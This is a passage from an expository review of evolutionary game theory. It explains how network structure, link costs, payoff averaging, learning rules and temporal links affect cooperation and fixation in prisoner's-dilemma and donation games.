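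Poncela and colleagues tested whether the wiring or the position of the cooperators mattered more by shuffling each separately. When they reassigned the strategies at random, keeping the same number of cooperators, cooperation remained high. When they rearranged the links without changing any player's degree, cooperation fell far below the level on Barabási–Albert networks. They also ran new games on a fixed network that had been grown at T = 2.1, and it supported much more cooperation than a Barabási–Albert network. Cooperation can therefore stay high despite isolated defecting hubs, as long as the cooperating hubs remain connected and reach most of the other players.

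### Networks designed for high temptation

The networks considered so far arise from general rules of growth or rewiring. In *Density amplifiers of cooperation for spatial games* (2024), Svoboda and Chatterjee instead designed networks on which a small initial share of cooperators almost always takes over the whole population, even at temptations well above 2. They prove this for three update rules. In the first, all players copy their best-earning neighbour at the same time. In the second, a random link is chosen at each step, and the player who earned less copies the other. The third also uses a random link but applies the Fermi rule.

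Their design for the first two rules is a long line in which hubs alternate with small connecting players. T, rounded up to a whole number, determines the size of each part:

- Each hub has 10T² − 2T leaves.
- Each connecting player has T leaves.
- Between each hub and the connecting player next to it, T − 1 bridge players are linked to both.

A hub then has 10T² neighbours in all, and a connecting player has 3T.

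Cooperation starts from a hub that happens to cooperate and has at least T cooperating neighbours. The hub earns at least as much as a defecting leaf, which gets T, and Svoboda and Chatterjee let cooperators win ties, so it can convert its leaves. (They slightly raise the defectors' payoffs beforehand, so the tie rule doesn't favour cooperation.) The hub might still copy a bridge or connecting player that defects, but it has many leaves, so it is more likely to gain followers first. Once it has 3T² cooperating neighbours, no defector can convert it, because a connecting player with 3T neighbours can earn no more than 3T × T. Svoboda and Chatterjee prove that each such hub has at least a 3/16 chance of reaching this point, and a large network has many of them.

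| T | Neighbours per hub | Cooperating neighbours that make a hub permanent | Hubs among 10,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 12 | about 240 |
| 4 | 160 | 48 | about 60 |
| 6 | 360 | 108 | about 27 |

The connecting players solve the problem that isolated the hubs in Li and colleagues' chain. A permanent hub converts the connecting player beside it and the bridges between them, and the connecting player then converts its own leaves. The connecting player now has 2T cooperating neighbours and earns 2T. If the next hub defects and has already converted its own followers to defection, it earns only T by exploiting the connecting player, so it can copy that player and start cooperating. The bridges on its side help it remain a cooperator. Once they cooperate too, the hub has T cooperating neighbours, just enough to start converting its leaves.

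For the Fermi rule, the design needs no bridges, and the connecting players have no leaves. A cooperating connecting player can occasionally convert a defecting hub without earning more than it does. A converted hub whose leaves all cooperate is extremely unlikely to switch back to defecting. At T = 2, the number of such hubs is more than ten billion times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one.

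For the design with bridges, the guarantee applies to large populations in which each of the n players starts as a cooperator with probability at least n^(−1/(3T+3)). Cooperators then take over with probability at least 1 − e^(−0.2·n^(1/3)), which approaches 1 as n grows. The required starting probability falls towards zero as n grows, but very slowly. At T = 2, it is 36 per cent for 10,000 players and drops below 5 per cent only above about 500 billion players.

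In simulations with 10,000 players, cooperators did much better than the formula requires. At T = 2, they almost always won when they started with 4 per cent of players on the network with bridges, with one link updated at a time, or 2 per cent on the other network under the Fermi rule. At T = 4 and T = 6, their success rose more slowly with their initial share, partly because the same number of players formed fewer hubs.

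Svoboda and Chatterjee also prove that the time to full cooperation grows no faster than the square of the population size. But for the network with bridges, their bound multiplies that square by (20T)^(2T), which is about 2.6 million at T = 2. Each network is built for a particular temptation, and the hubs it needs grow with the square of T.

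## Does the advantage survive costly links, averaged payoffs or other ways of learning?

Most of the results so far assume that links cost nothing, that players compare total payoffs and that they copy neighbours who earned more. A link cost of about a quarter of the reward per game begins to cancel the advantage that hubs give cooperators, and averaging payoffs removes nearly all of it. The advantage also disappears if players choose the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying them.

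### Costly links

Suppose every game costs each player h, whichever strategy it uses. If a star's centre cooperates along with m of its n leaves, the centre earns m − hn at S = 0, and a defecting leaf earns T − h. The centre is safe if

T < m − h(n − 1).

With 20 leaves, ten of them cooperators, the limit on T is 10 when links are free and 4.3 at h = 0.3. At h = 0.5 the limit is 0.5, so the centre is not safe at any temptation above 1.

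The same reasoning applies to other networks. Take a cooperator with z neighbours, x of whom cooperate, next to a defector with k neighbours, y of whom cooperate. The cooperator is safe if

x − yT > h(z − k).

On a regular network, z equals k, so h has no effect. But a hub with 50 neighbours loses 48h more per round than a neighbour with two.

Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with proportional imitation among 5,000 players with an average degree of 8. Half of the players cooperated at the start. The participation cost, h, made no difference on random regular graphs but a large difference on Barabási–Albert networks. At h = 0.3, the Barabási–Albert networks had more cooperation than the regular graphs only up to a temptation of T = 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only up to T = 1.1.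 At h = 1, they had no advantage at any temptation. A version of the donation game gave similar results.

At T = 1.5, players with more neighbours earned more and changed strategy less often as long as the cost of a link was below about 0.24. Above that cost, they earned less and changed more often, so strategies spread from players with few neighbours to the hubs.

At the start, half of a cooperating hub's neighbours cooperate, so it earns an average of 0.5 per game, enough to cover a link cost h of up to 0.5. But cooperation often falls before the hubs rebuild it, as Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007) observed in runs at T = 1.8 in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*. Once the share of cooperators around a hub drops below h, each link costs the hub more than it brings in. This probably explains why the limit on h is well below 0.5.

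Link costs can also let a cooperating leaf convert a defecting centre, which can't happen in a star with free links. With 20 leaves, five of them cooperators, T = 1.5 and h = 0.5, a defecting centre earns 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, while each leaf loses only 0.5, so the centre may copy a cooperating leaf. It then earns −5, less than any of its leaves, and soon copies a defecting one. Such a conversion can't last in any star. With n leaves, m of them cooperators, it happens only if mT < h(n − 1), but the converted centre is safe only if m > T + h(n − 1), and no m satisfies both.

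When h is greater than T, every game gives a negative payoff, and a hub loses the most because it plays the most games. In Masuda's simulations, players with few neighbours then kept their initial strategies for a very long time, sometimes more than 300,000 generations. After 5,000 generations, about half of the players on Barabási–Albert networks were still cooperating, more than on the regular networks. Masuda attributes this apparent advantage to the slow dynamics and expects it to disappear eventually.

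Adding a bonus to every game can also disrupt the feedback. Suppose a defecting hub has 50 neighbours, and its only cooperating neighbour is a hub with 40 neighbours, 39 of whom cooperate. At T = 1.5, the defecting hub earns 1.5 and the cooperating hub earns 39, so the defecting hub can copy it. If each game gives both players an extra 5, the totals become 251.5 and 239, and the defecting hub no longer has a reason to switch. When Tomassini and colleagues added 5 to every payoff, some populations became highly cooperative, while others ended with almost everyone defecting. Subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation.

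### Averaged payoffs

When players compare averaged payoffs, a cooperating hub can't score more than 1, because it gets at most 1 from each game. A defecting leaf linked only to that hub scores T, which is above 1. So in a star, a single defecting leaf is enough to convert the centre eventually.

When payoffs are averaged over links and T = 1.5, a cooperating centre with 19 cooperators among its 20 leaves earns 0.95, while the defecting leaf earns 1.5. The centre picks that leaf one time in 20 and copies it with probability (1.5 − 0.95)/1.5 ≈ 0.37, so it keeps cooperating for about 55 rounds on average. Once it defects, it averages 1.43 and its cooperating leaves earn nothing, so each of them copies it with probability 0.95 in the next update. With accumulated payoffs, the cooperating centre would earn 19 and would not copy the defecting leaf at any T below 19.

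In larger networks, a cooperating hub can still be safe if its defecting neighbours have few cooperators to exploit. At T = 1.5, a hub with 80 per cent cooperating neighbours scores 0.8, while a defector with half its neighbours cooperating scores 0.75. But having more links no longer raises the hub's score, so it needs a cooperative neighbourhood, as a player on a lattice does.

Tomassini and colleagues compared accumulated and averaged payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks with 10,000 players and an average degree of 4. With averaged payoffs, cooperation fell to levels comparable with those on regular and random networks. They also divided each player's total payoff by k^d, where k is the player's degree, and raised d from 0 (accumulated payoffs) to 1 (averaged payoffs). Cooperation declined steadily as d rose, at every temptation between 1 and 2.

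Szolnoki and colleagues used a different mixture,

αP + (1 − α)P/k,

where P is a player's accumulated payoff and k its degree. At α = 1, cooperation dominated up to T = 2. At α = 0, it practically died out above T = 1.2.

Even a small α gives hubs a considerable advantage, because a player's score is its average payoff multiplied by 1 + α(k − 1). In a star where half of the n leaves cooperate, the centre is safe if T < [1 + α(n − 1)]/2.

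| α | Limit on T with 20 leaves | Limit on T with 100 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 25.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 5.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At α = 0.05, the centre with 20 leaves is no longer protected at any T above 1, but the one with 100 leaves is still protected at some of these values. This fits Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, in which cooperation lasted longest at the hubs.

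When α was close to 0, the hubs were still mostly cooperators, even though cooperation was rare elsewhere. But they often switched to defection and back, so they had too little time to spread cooperation to their neighbours. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that averaging harms cooperators because they can't keep the hubs they win. As long as α was above 0, strategies generally spread from players with more neighbours to players with fewer.

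Averaging payoffs makes the population less sensitive to strategy changes at a few hubs. Tomassini and colleagues let populations settle, then changed the strategies of one to five hubs and watched for another 6,000 steps. With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, about one in six prisoner's dilemma runs did not return to its earlier level of cooperation. With averaged payoffs, the change had no noticeable effect.

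### When is it fair to add payoffs up?

Adding up payoffs assumes that each extra neighbour brings another full game. In *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009) defend this assumption for social networks, where some people have far more contacts than others, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities. Masuda also prefers accumulated payoffs because their meaning is clearer.

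Tomassini and colleagues (2007) object that the usual simulations don't explain how the hubs acquired their links. Preferential attachment gives new links to players who already have many, without any cost to them, and the game begins only once the network is complete. If forming links were costly, such large hubs might never develop.

Both papers say averaging may be justified when a person with many contacts meets each of them less often. A star shows a problem with this argument. If the centre has time for only L games per round and divides them equally among its n leaves, each leaf also plays only L/n games. A cooperating centre with m cooperating leaves earns Lm/n and a defecting leaf earns LT/n, so the centre is still safe if T < m, because the time limit reduces every payoff by the same factor. Averaging instead counts the game between them as a full game for the leaf but only 1/n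 of a game for the centre. It therefore fits players who judge a strategy by its success per game better than it fits players who are short of time.

A fixed cost of maintaining each link lowers everyone's average payoff by the same h, so it cannot change who copies whom when payoffs are averaged. Modelling such a cost requires subtracting it from accumulated payoffs, as Masuda does, although both papers also suggest that averaging roughly captures it.

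Luthi and colleagues propose a third method. Before adding up a player's payoffs, they subtract from each one the amount the player could have guaranteed itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, this is P, the payoff for mutual defection. A bonus or cost that applies to every game then cancels out, because it changes the payoff and the guaranteed amount equally. When P is 0, as in the standard weak game, the method is the same as accumulating payoffs.

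The method keeps the hub's benefit from playing many games but removes any payoff for merely taking part. At P = 0.2, for example, a cooperator scores −0.2 against each defector instead of 0, and a defecting hub surrounded by defectors scores 0 per neighbour instead of 0.2. In tests on Barabási–Albert networks of 4,900 players, with S = 0 and P between 0 and 1, unequal degrees still increased cooperation, but less than with ordinary accumulated payoffs.

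How appropriate that is depends on whether players can refuse a costly game. If they can, they should cut links that give them a net loss, and the network would change. Masuda acknowledges that the simulations don't allow this, and expects players to cut all their links when costs are very high. But Masuda mentions environmental problems and political conflicts, where people often have to take part and even the best available outcome may be a loss, so having more contacts can mean losing more.

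Pacheco and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original scale-free results, consider another kind of cost, in a version of the dilemma where benefits may be proportional to what cooperators spend. Suppose each cooperator divides a total of c equally among its games, and each unit spent gives the partner r units. A cooperating centre with 50 leaves, half of them cooperators, then earns 25rc − c, or 49c at r = 2. If it spent c on every game, it would earn 50c − 50c = 0. A defecting leaf gets only rc/50 from the centre when the contribution is divided, so it is unlikely to out-earn the centre. Cooperating hubs are therefore at less risk when they divide a fixed contribution than when they spend a fixed amount on each game. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, also conclude that whether unequal degrees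 favour cooperation depends largely on how individuals interact.

### Other ways of learning

The choice of learning rule can matter as much as the choice of payoffs. The table shows a cooperating hub with 50 leaves, half of them cooperators, in the weak game at T = 1.7. Payoffs are accumulated and links are free unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff it is compared with | Chance that the hub defects next round |
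|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 25 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Proportional imitation, h = 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| Proportional imitation, averaged payoffs | 0.5 | 1.7 | 35% |
| Copying the best neighbour | 25 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 25 | 1.7 | less than one in a billion |
| Fermi rule, β = 0.1 | 25 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Fermi rule, β = 0.01 | 25 | 1.7 | 22% |
| Best response, used 10% of the time | 25 | 42.5 | 10% |

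Under proportional imitation, a hub can keep its strategy long after a leaf has begun to earn more, because the formula divides by the larger degree. Luthi and colleagues consider this delay unrealistic and divide instead by the difference between the most the neighbour could earn and the least the player could earn. In the star described earlier, with 20 leaves, ten cooperators and T = 12, the centre keeps its strategy for 240 rounds on average under the usual formula but only 12 under theirs. Barabási–Albert networks still had much more cooperation with accumulated than with averaged payoffs under the new formula, so the advantage does not depend on the delay.

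When players copy their best-scoring neighbour, a cooperating hub also keeps cooperating as long as no defecting neighbour earns more than it does. But if one does, the hub may switch immediately, before that neighbour's payoff has time to fall. In the earlier example of two linked stars at T = 1.5, the cooperating centre usually kept cooperating through the first round under proportional imitation, then earned more than the defecting centre. If everyone copies their best-scoring neighbour at once, the cooperating centre defects at the first update, and everyone in both stars is defecting after the second.

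Tomassini and colleagues found that, on Barabási–Albert networks, this rule produced roughly as much cooperation as proportional imitation at low temptations, but much less at high ones. In about a fifth of the runs at T = 1.8, cooperation never recovered from its initial fall. Cooperation was higher and more stable when players updated one at a time. A defecting hub then loses some of its cooperating neighbours, and part of its income, before its other neighbours compare themselves with it.

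*Evolutionary game theory* compares learning rules on networks of 10,000 players with an average degree of 8. When players copied their best neighbour, Erdős–Rényi networks had more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma than Barabási–Albert or random regular networks. Under proportional imitation, cooperation rose with the inequality of degrees, but it rose much less than in the snowdrift game, where S is positive. The review argues that the feedback works only when S is positive, because a cooperator then gains even from neighbours who defect.

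This condition is too strict, because a cooperating hub with enough cooperating neighbours still gains from extra links when S is negative, as shown earlier. The review's figures are compatible with the high cooperation seen in other simulations at S = 0, because they average over values of S down to −1, where even large hubs do poorly.

Under the Fermi rule, a large hub keeps some protection even when β, which sets how strongly payoffs influence copying, is fairly small, because the hub's lead in accumulated payoff can be more than 20 points. At β = 0.1, the hub in the table lasts about 23 rounds on average, and a defecting leaf that compares itself with the hub copies it 91 per cent of the time. At β = 0.01, the leaf copies the hub 56 per cent of the time, little more than chance. The review found the same trend on scale-free networks, where the results at β = 10 resembled those for proportional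 imitation and the effect of the network weakened as β fell to 0.01.

Under best response, each player chooses whichever strategy would earn it more against its neighbours' current strategies, without comparing its payoff with theirs. The hub in the table would earn 42.5 by defecting instead of 25, so it defects whenever it revises its strategy. Under imitation, the hub compares its 25 with the 1.7 a leaf earned by defecting, not with the 42.5 it could earn itself, so defection looks unprofitable.

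Best response also removes the hub's influence. Players ignore how much their neighbours earned, so a cooperating hub cannot convert its neighbours and a defecting hub cannot reduce its own payoff by spreading defection. Every player who revises its strategy, hub or leaf, defects because defecting pays more. The only exception is at S = 0, where a player with no cooperating neighbours earns nothing from either strategy.

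*Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, by the same researchers as the review, tested best response on lattices, random networks, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network. Each player revised its strategy with probability 0.1 per round. When half of the players cooperated at the start, every network gave practically the same results as a well-mixed population. Running the simulations ten times as long or updating players one at a time made no difference. The researchers had expected no network effect in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is always the best reply. They were more surprised to find almost none in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt.

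They suggest that real economic decision-makers may act more by best response than by imitation, which would make networks less important than the imitation models imply. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) likewise reports that under best response, the gains seen with imitation appear only in limited cases. It also reports that in some games with three strategies, best response can increase cooperation on networks where imitation reduces it.

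## Why do fixation studies find that hubs make cooperation harder?

Simulations that start with many cooperators usually end with more cooperation on scale-free networks than on regular ones. But studies of the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population, usually find that scale-free networks make cooperation harder. When links never change, these networks tend to raise the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, (b/c)*. A single cooperator then needs a larger benefit b per unit of cost c before selection favours it, so it can withstand only a smaller temptation T.

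The two kinds of study start with different numbers of cooperators, and they also make different assumptions about whom players copy.

### Weak selection and death–birth updating

Most fixation studies use the donation game and give each player a fitness of 1 + δP, where P is the player's payoff and δ is the strength of selection. Under weak selection, δ is close to zero. At δ = 0.01, a player who earns 5 has a fitness of 1.05 and is only 5 per cent more likely to be copied than one who earns nothing. Assuming weak selection makes exact calculations possible and suits cases where the game is only one of many influences on a player's success.

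Under death–birth updating, one random player dies at each step, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy. Each neighbour wins with probability proportional to its fitness. In a social setting, a random player gives up its strategy and copies a neighbour. The player's own payoff has no effect on this choice, so a hub cannot keep its strategy by earning a lot.

Selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator in a random position takes over a population of N players with a probability above 1/N.

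### The rule for regular networks

For regular networks, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a short condition. If every player has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same vacancy. Copying tends to place players next to others with the same strategy. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not counting the vacant position. It therefore receives b more than the defector, but it loses c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator is ahead by b − ck, so it leads when b/c is above k. If every player has four neighbours, cooperation requires b/c above 4, which corresponds to T below 1.33 when S = 1 − T.

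The rule assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k, and it depends on how strategies spread. Under what Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, the updating player can keep its own strategy, with a probability that reflects its fitness, and the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. Under birth–death updating, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation on a regular network, because a cooperator competes with the defector next to it. That defector benefits from the cooperator, which cancels out the advantage of the cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour.

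Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated random and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 players, using the average degree as k. The rule worked fairly well, but less well on the scale-free networks, where degrees varied most.

### A formula for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact condition for any network under weak selection, death–birth updating and averaged payoffs. The method traces strategies backwards in time. A player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, and so on, so a strategy's ancestry follows a random walk along the links. Two players have a common ancestor when their walks meet.

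Let τ_ij be the average number of steps before walkers starting at nodes i and j meet, if one of the two, chosen at random, moves at each step. It is zero when i and j are the same node. Otherwise,

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik),

where p_ik is the chance that a walker at i moves to k. If all links are equally strong, this is 1 divided by i's degree for each of its neighbours. The equations for all pairs of nodes form a linear system that a computer can solve quickly.

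The condition uses three averages of these times. Each average, t_n, is the mean meeting time for the two ends of an n-step random walk that starts at a node chosen with probability proportional to its degree. Allen and colleagues show that t_n is also the expected total time during which players n steps apart have different strategies. If A is the expected time until everyone has the same strategy, these players have the same strategy for an expected A − t_n of that time.

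When a player dies, its neighbours compete for the vacancy, and these rivals are two steps from one another. A cooperator must therefore earn more on average than a player two steps away:

−cA + b(A − t_1) > −c(A − t_2) + b(A − t_3).

On the left, the cooperator pays c for the whole time and receives b from a neighbour while that neighbour cooperates. On the right, the rival pays c only while it cooperates too, and receives b while its own neighbour, three steps from the original cooperator, cooperates. A cancels out, which leaves b(t_3 − t_1) > c·t_2. If t_3 is greater than t_1,

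(b/c)* = t_2 / (t_3 − t_1).

The numerator reflects how long rivals avoid the cost, and the denominator reflects how much more help the cooperator gets than its rivals. If t_3 equals t_1, the cooperator gets no extra help, so no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If t_3 is smaller than t_1, selection can favour spite, which means paying a cost to harm others. The formula is exact only for very small δ, but it agreed closely with simulations in which cooperation reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent.

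### One star and two joined stars

Solving the equations for three simple networks gives the following values. The stars have very many leaves.

| Network | t_1 | t_2 | t_3 | (b/c)* | T and S at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 100 players with 4 neighbours each | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.3 | 1.31 and −0.31 |
| One star | 3 | 2 | 3 | none | none |
| Two equal stars joined at their hubs | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.67 and −0.67 |

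A single star never favours cooperation. When the hub dies, its leaves compete to replace it. They all had the same partner, so they received the same benefit, but the cooperating leaves ended up with c less. When a leaf dies, the hub replaces it without competition. Payoffs can therefore only hurt cooperators, however strong selection is and whether players average or accumulate their payoffs. Under proportional imitation, by contrast, a cooperator at the hub can be completely safe, because it compares its own large payoff with a leaf's.

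When two stars are joined, cooperators in one can outcompete defectors in the other. Suppose everyone in one star cooperates and everyone in the other defects. The cooperators have an average payoff close to b − c, and the defectors have close to 0. When either hub dies, the other hub competes with the dead hub's leaves for the vacancy, and the cooperators' higher payoff gives them an advantage. But a lone cooperator must first take over one star, where it is at a disadvantage. The advantage between stars outweighs this disadvantage, for two large stars, if 2b > 5c, or equivalently 2(b − c) > 3c.

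The threshold is slightly higher for smaller stars, about 2.6 with 20 leaves each. It also rises as the two stars become less equal in size. Using the same model, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues found in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* that if one large star has α times as many leaves as the other, the threshold is (8 + α + 1/α)/4. This is 2.5 for equal stars and about 4.5 if one has ten times as many leaves as the other.

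Placing one player between two equal hubs raises the threshold only from 2.5 to 3, and a longer chain lowers it towards 2. Under proportional imitation, by contrast, a single intermediate player with few links could prevent a cooperating hub from ever converting a defecting one. Such a player cannot block conversion completely under death–birth updating, because a hub sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less than it did.

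Joining more stars helps further. When the hubs of m large stars are all linked to one another, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which is 2 for three stars and approaches 1.5 as m grows. A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to T = 3 and S = −2. The average degree of this network is close to 2 if the stars are large enough, so cooperation needs a lower ratio than on any large regular network with the same average degree. So whether hubs make fixation harder depends on what they are linked to.

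These temptations apply only to the donation game. For other payoffs, Allen and colleagues compare a single cooperator's chance of taking over with a single defector's chance of doing so among cooperators. With R = 1 and P = 0, the cooperator has the better chance when

T < σ + S, where σ = [(b/c)* + 1] / [(b/c)* − 1].

For the two joined stars, σ is 7/3, so the limit in the weak game is T = 2.33 instead of 1.67. For one star, σ is 1, so selection does not favor cooperators in any prisoner's dilemma.

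In the weak game, the threshold also depends on how success is defined. On a large regular network where everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector if T is below 1.67. By Ohtsuki and colleagues' more general condition, a cooperator's chance of taking over is still better than 1/N for T up to 1.92. In the donation game, the two tests give the same threshold.

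### Why ordinary scale-free networks do worse

Large, well-separated stars are unusual. Allen and colleagues calculated (b/c)* for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, produced by ten models, including Barabási–Albert growth. Selection could favour cooperation on 71 per cent of the networks, and (b/c)* was higher than the average degree on all of these. On the other 29 per cent, selection could not favour cooperation however large the benefit was.

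Cooperation does best when partners choose each other often. Let p_i be the chance that, if player i picks a random neighbour and that neighbour picks one of its own neighbours at random, the second pick is i. On a regular network, where every player has k links, p_i is 1/k. On networks where distant parts of the population have little effect on one another, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c)* is 1 divided by a weighted average of the p_i. A player whose neighbours all have four links has a p_i of 1/4, but a player whose neighbours are all hubs with 50 links has a p_i of only 1/50. A hub counts only once in the average degree, but it lowers p_i for many players because it has many neighbours and rarely picks any one of them.

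Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) reached a milder conclusion in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*. In their approximation, which uses death–birth updating and accumulated payoffs, the threshold stays at the average degree, and unequal degrees only weaken the effect of selection. This fails for a single star, where the average degree is just under 2 but no ratio favours cooperation. The approximation includes how many neighbours players have but not which players are linked, and Allen and colleagues found networks with identical lists of degrees but different thresholds.

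### What produces the conflict

The starting number of cooperators alone makes a decisive difference. In the standard model used for stationary levels, with proportional imitation and S at or below 0, a lone cooperator earns 0 or less, while each of its neighbours earns T from it. Nobody copies it, and eventually it copies one of them. Its fixation probability is therefore zero on every network, including networks where almost everyone ends up cooperating if half the players start as cooperators.

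Even on a hub with 50 neighbours, a lone cooperator accumulates −50 when b = 3 and c = 1. If 25 of those neighbours cooperated, it would accumulate 25. When half the population starts out cooperating, hubs have this support from the first round.

A newcomer's position still matters when payoffs have little effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues show that without selection, a newcomer's chance of taking over is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. On a network of N nodes with an average degree of 4, that chance is 12.5/N for a newcomer with 50 neighbours and 0.5/N for one with two. But a defector gains just as much as a cooperator from starting on a hub, and most randomly placed newcomers start on nodes with few neighbours because most nodes have few.

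The copying rule also contributes. Take a cooperating hub with 20 leaves, 15 of them cooperators, again at b = 3 and c = 1. The hub accumulates 25 and a defecting leaf earns 3. Under proportional imitation, the hub cannot switch to defection while it earns more than its leaves. Under imitation updating with δ = 0.01, it switches about 24 per cent of the time when it updates, and under death–birth updating about 25 per cent. The leaves readily copy the hub under all three rules.

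Weak selection is only part of the reason. In this example, raising δ to 1 would reduce the hub's chance of switching under imitation updating only to 22 per cent, because its fitness still competes with the combined fitness of 20 leaves. The main reason is that players sometimes copy neighbours who earned less, and a hub has many such neighbours.

Averaged payoffs can't explain the conflict by themselves either. Averaging removes most of the hubs' advantage in simulations that start with many cooperators, and Allen and colleagues use it for their main results. But Li, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation*, used accumulated payoffs and imitation updating and still found a higher (b/c)* on static scale-free networks than on static random regular ones. They attribute the conflict to the difference between starting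 with many cooperators and starting with one.

### Links that come and go

The ranking can reverse if links are active only part of the time. This is the main finding of Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, the published version of the 2023 preprint. In the preprint, they began with scale-free and random regular networks of 200 players, with an average degree of 6, and made a sequence of 100 snapshots, each containing a random share of the links. Each snapshot lasted a fixed number of rounds, between 1,000 and 10,000. One player updated per round, so each player updated about 5 to 50 times per snapshot.

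With 30 per cent of the links active at a time, an average of 1.8 per player, the scale-free networks had a lower (b/c)* than the regular ones at every snapshot length tested. With 70 per cent active, or 4.2 per player, the regular networks again had the lower value. The ranking reversed at a lower share of active links when snapshots lasted longer.

Within a single snapshot, a cooperator is less likely to take over the connected players on a scale-free network than on a regular one, but when it succeeds, it does so sooner. Speed matters because a completed takeover gives cooperators a strong position in the next snapshot, whereas an unfinished one leaves them scattered among defectors. Li, Meng and colleagues found that the time to fixation is proportional to the average time two random walkers take to meet. Hubs shorten that meeting time. In the earlier table, neighbouring walkers meet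 after about 3 steps on a large star, compared with 99 on the regular network of 100 players.

When few links are active, this gain in speed outweighs the lower chance of success within each snapshot. As more links become active, the gain shrinks until it no longer makes up for that lower chance.

Li, Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in records of contacts at a conference, in a hospital ward, among students and in an office. They divided each record into time windows and compared the resulting networks with random regular networks with the same number of links. Cooperators were more likely to take over the real networks than the regular ones when the windows were 30 minutes or two hours long, but less likely when they were six or twelve hours long and combined many more contacts. These results come from simulations on real contact patterns, so they don't show whether the people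 themselves cooperated.

### Hubs that are harder to replace

Hubs can also help cooperators again on static networks if they change strategy less often. In the earlier double-star example, infrequent updating gave a cooperating hub time to convert its leaves. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) connects this effect to the rule b/c > k. Its players copy a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness, as under death–birth updating, and the model averages payoffs.

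Let Q be the number of extra cooperating neighbours that a cooperator has compared with a defector. For a network with average degree k, their approximation gives

b/c > k/Q.

When everyone updates equally often, Q is 1, which gives the familiar rule. If each player with k neighbours updates at a rate of 1/k, cooperating hubs keep cooperating for longer, more of their neighbours copy them, and Q rises above 1. At an average degree of 6, a Q of 1.5 would lower the threshold from 6 to 4. When hubs update most often, Q is below 1 and the threshold rises.

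In calculations by Meng and colleagues on networks of about 100 players, scale-free networks kept their advantage when update rates fell even faster with degree, as fast as 1/k⁴. They also developed an algorithm to search for the update rates that give the lowest threshold on a given network.

Wang kept update rates equal and changed how players decide. Cooperation usually did better on scale-free networks when hubs gave more weight to their own experience. Wang also varied how many neighbours each player consults before copying one of them, again with averaged payoffs and weak selection. For a given total number of consultations, cooperation benefited when players with more neighbours consulted more of them.

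The reason is who competes with whom. Cooperators are at a disadvantage when a player compares its own payoff with a neighbour's, because the neighbour may have profited from the cooperator's donation. They have a better chance when a player compares two of its neighbours, because those two need not be linked, and consulting more neighbours produces more of these comparisons. A player that ignores its own payoff and consults only one neighbour makes no comparison, so payoffs don't affect its choice.

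### Sharing benefits and weighting links

Li, Zhang and colleagues also studied fixation when cooperators divide a fixed contribution among their games. Each cooperator contributes c in total, and its neighbours share a total benefit of b equally. The model still uses death–birth updating and accumulated payoffs.

With a fixed total, their approximation replaces the average degree with the harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/k. If half the players have two neighbours and half have six, the average degree is 4 but the harmonic mean is 3. On a large Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of 4, it is about 2.7. The harmonic mean is never above the average and usually falls further below it as degrees become more unequal, so hubs now make cooperation easier to establish. Simulations on small-world, random and scale-free networks agreed fairly well with this threshold.

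Sharing doesn't make a single star favor cooperation, though. The leaves all receive the same benefit from the hub, and a cooperating leaf's payoff is still c lower than a defecting leaf's. The approximation would predict a threshold close to 1 for a large star, so it is unreliable for very centralized networks.

Another way to help cooperators is to make some links stronger, so that players interact with certain neighbours and copy them more often. Allen and colleagues give an example in which each player in a large population has one special partner, joined by a link of weight w, and k other neighbours with links of weight 1. The threshold is

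(w + k)² / (w² + k).

With five other neighbours, it is 6 when all links are equal but about 1.5 when w is 20. The strong link makes the two partners choose each other most of the time, whatever other links they have.

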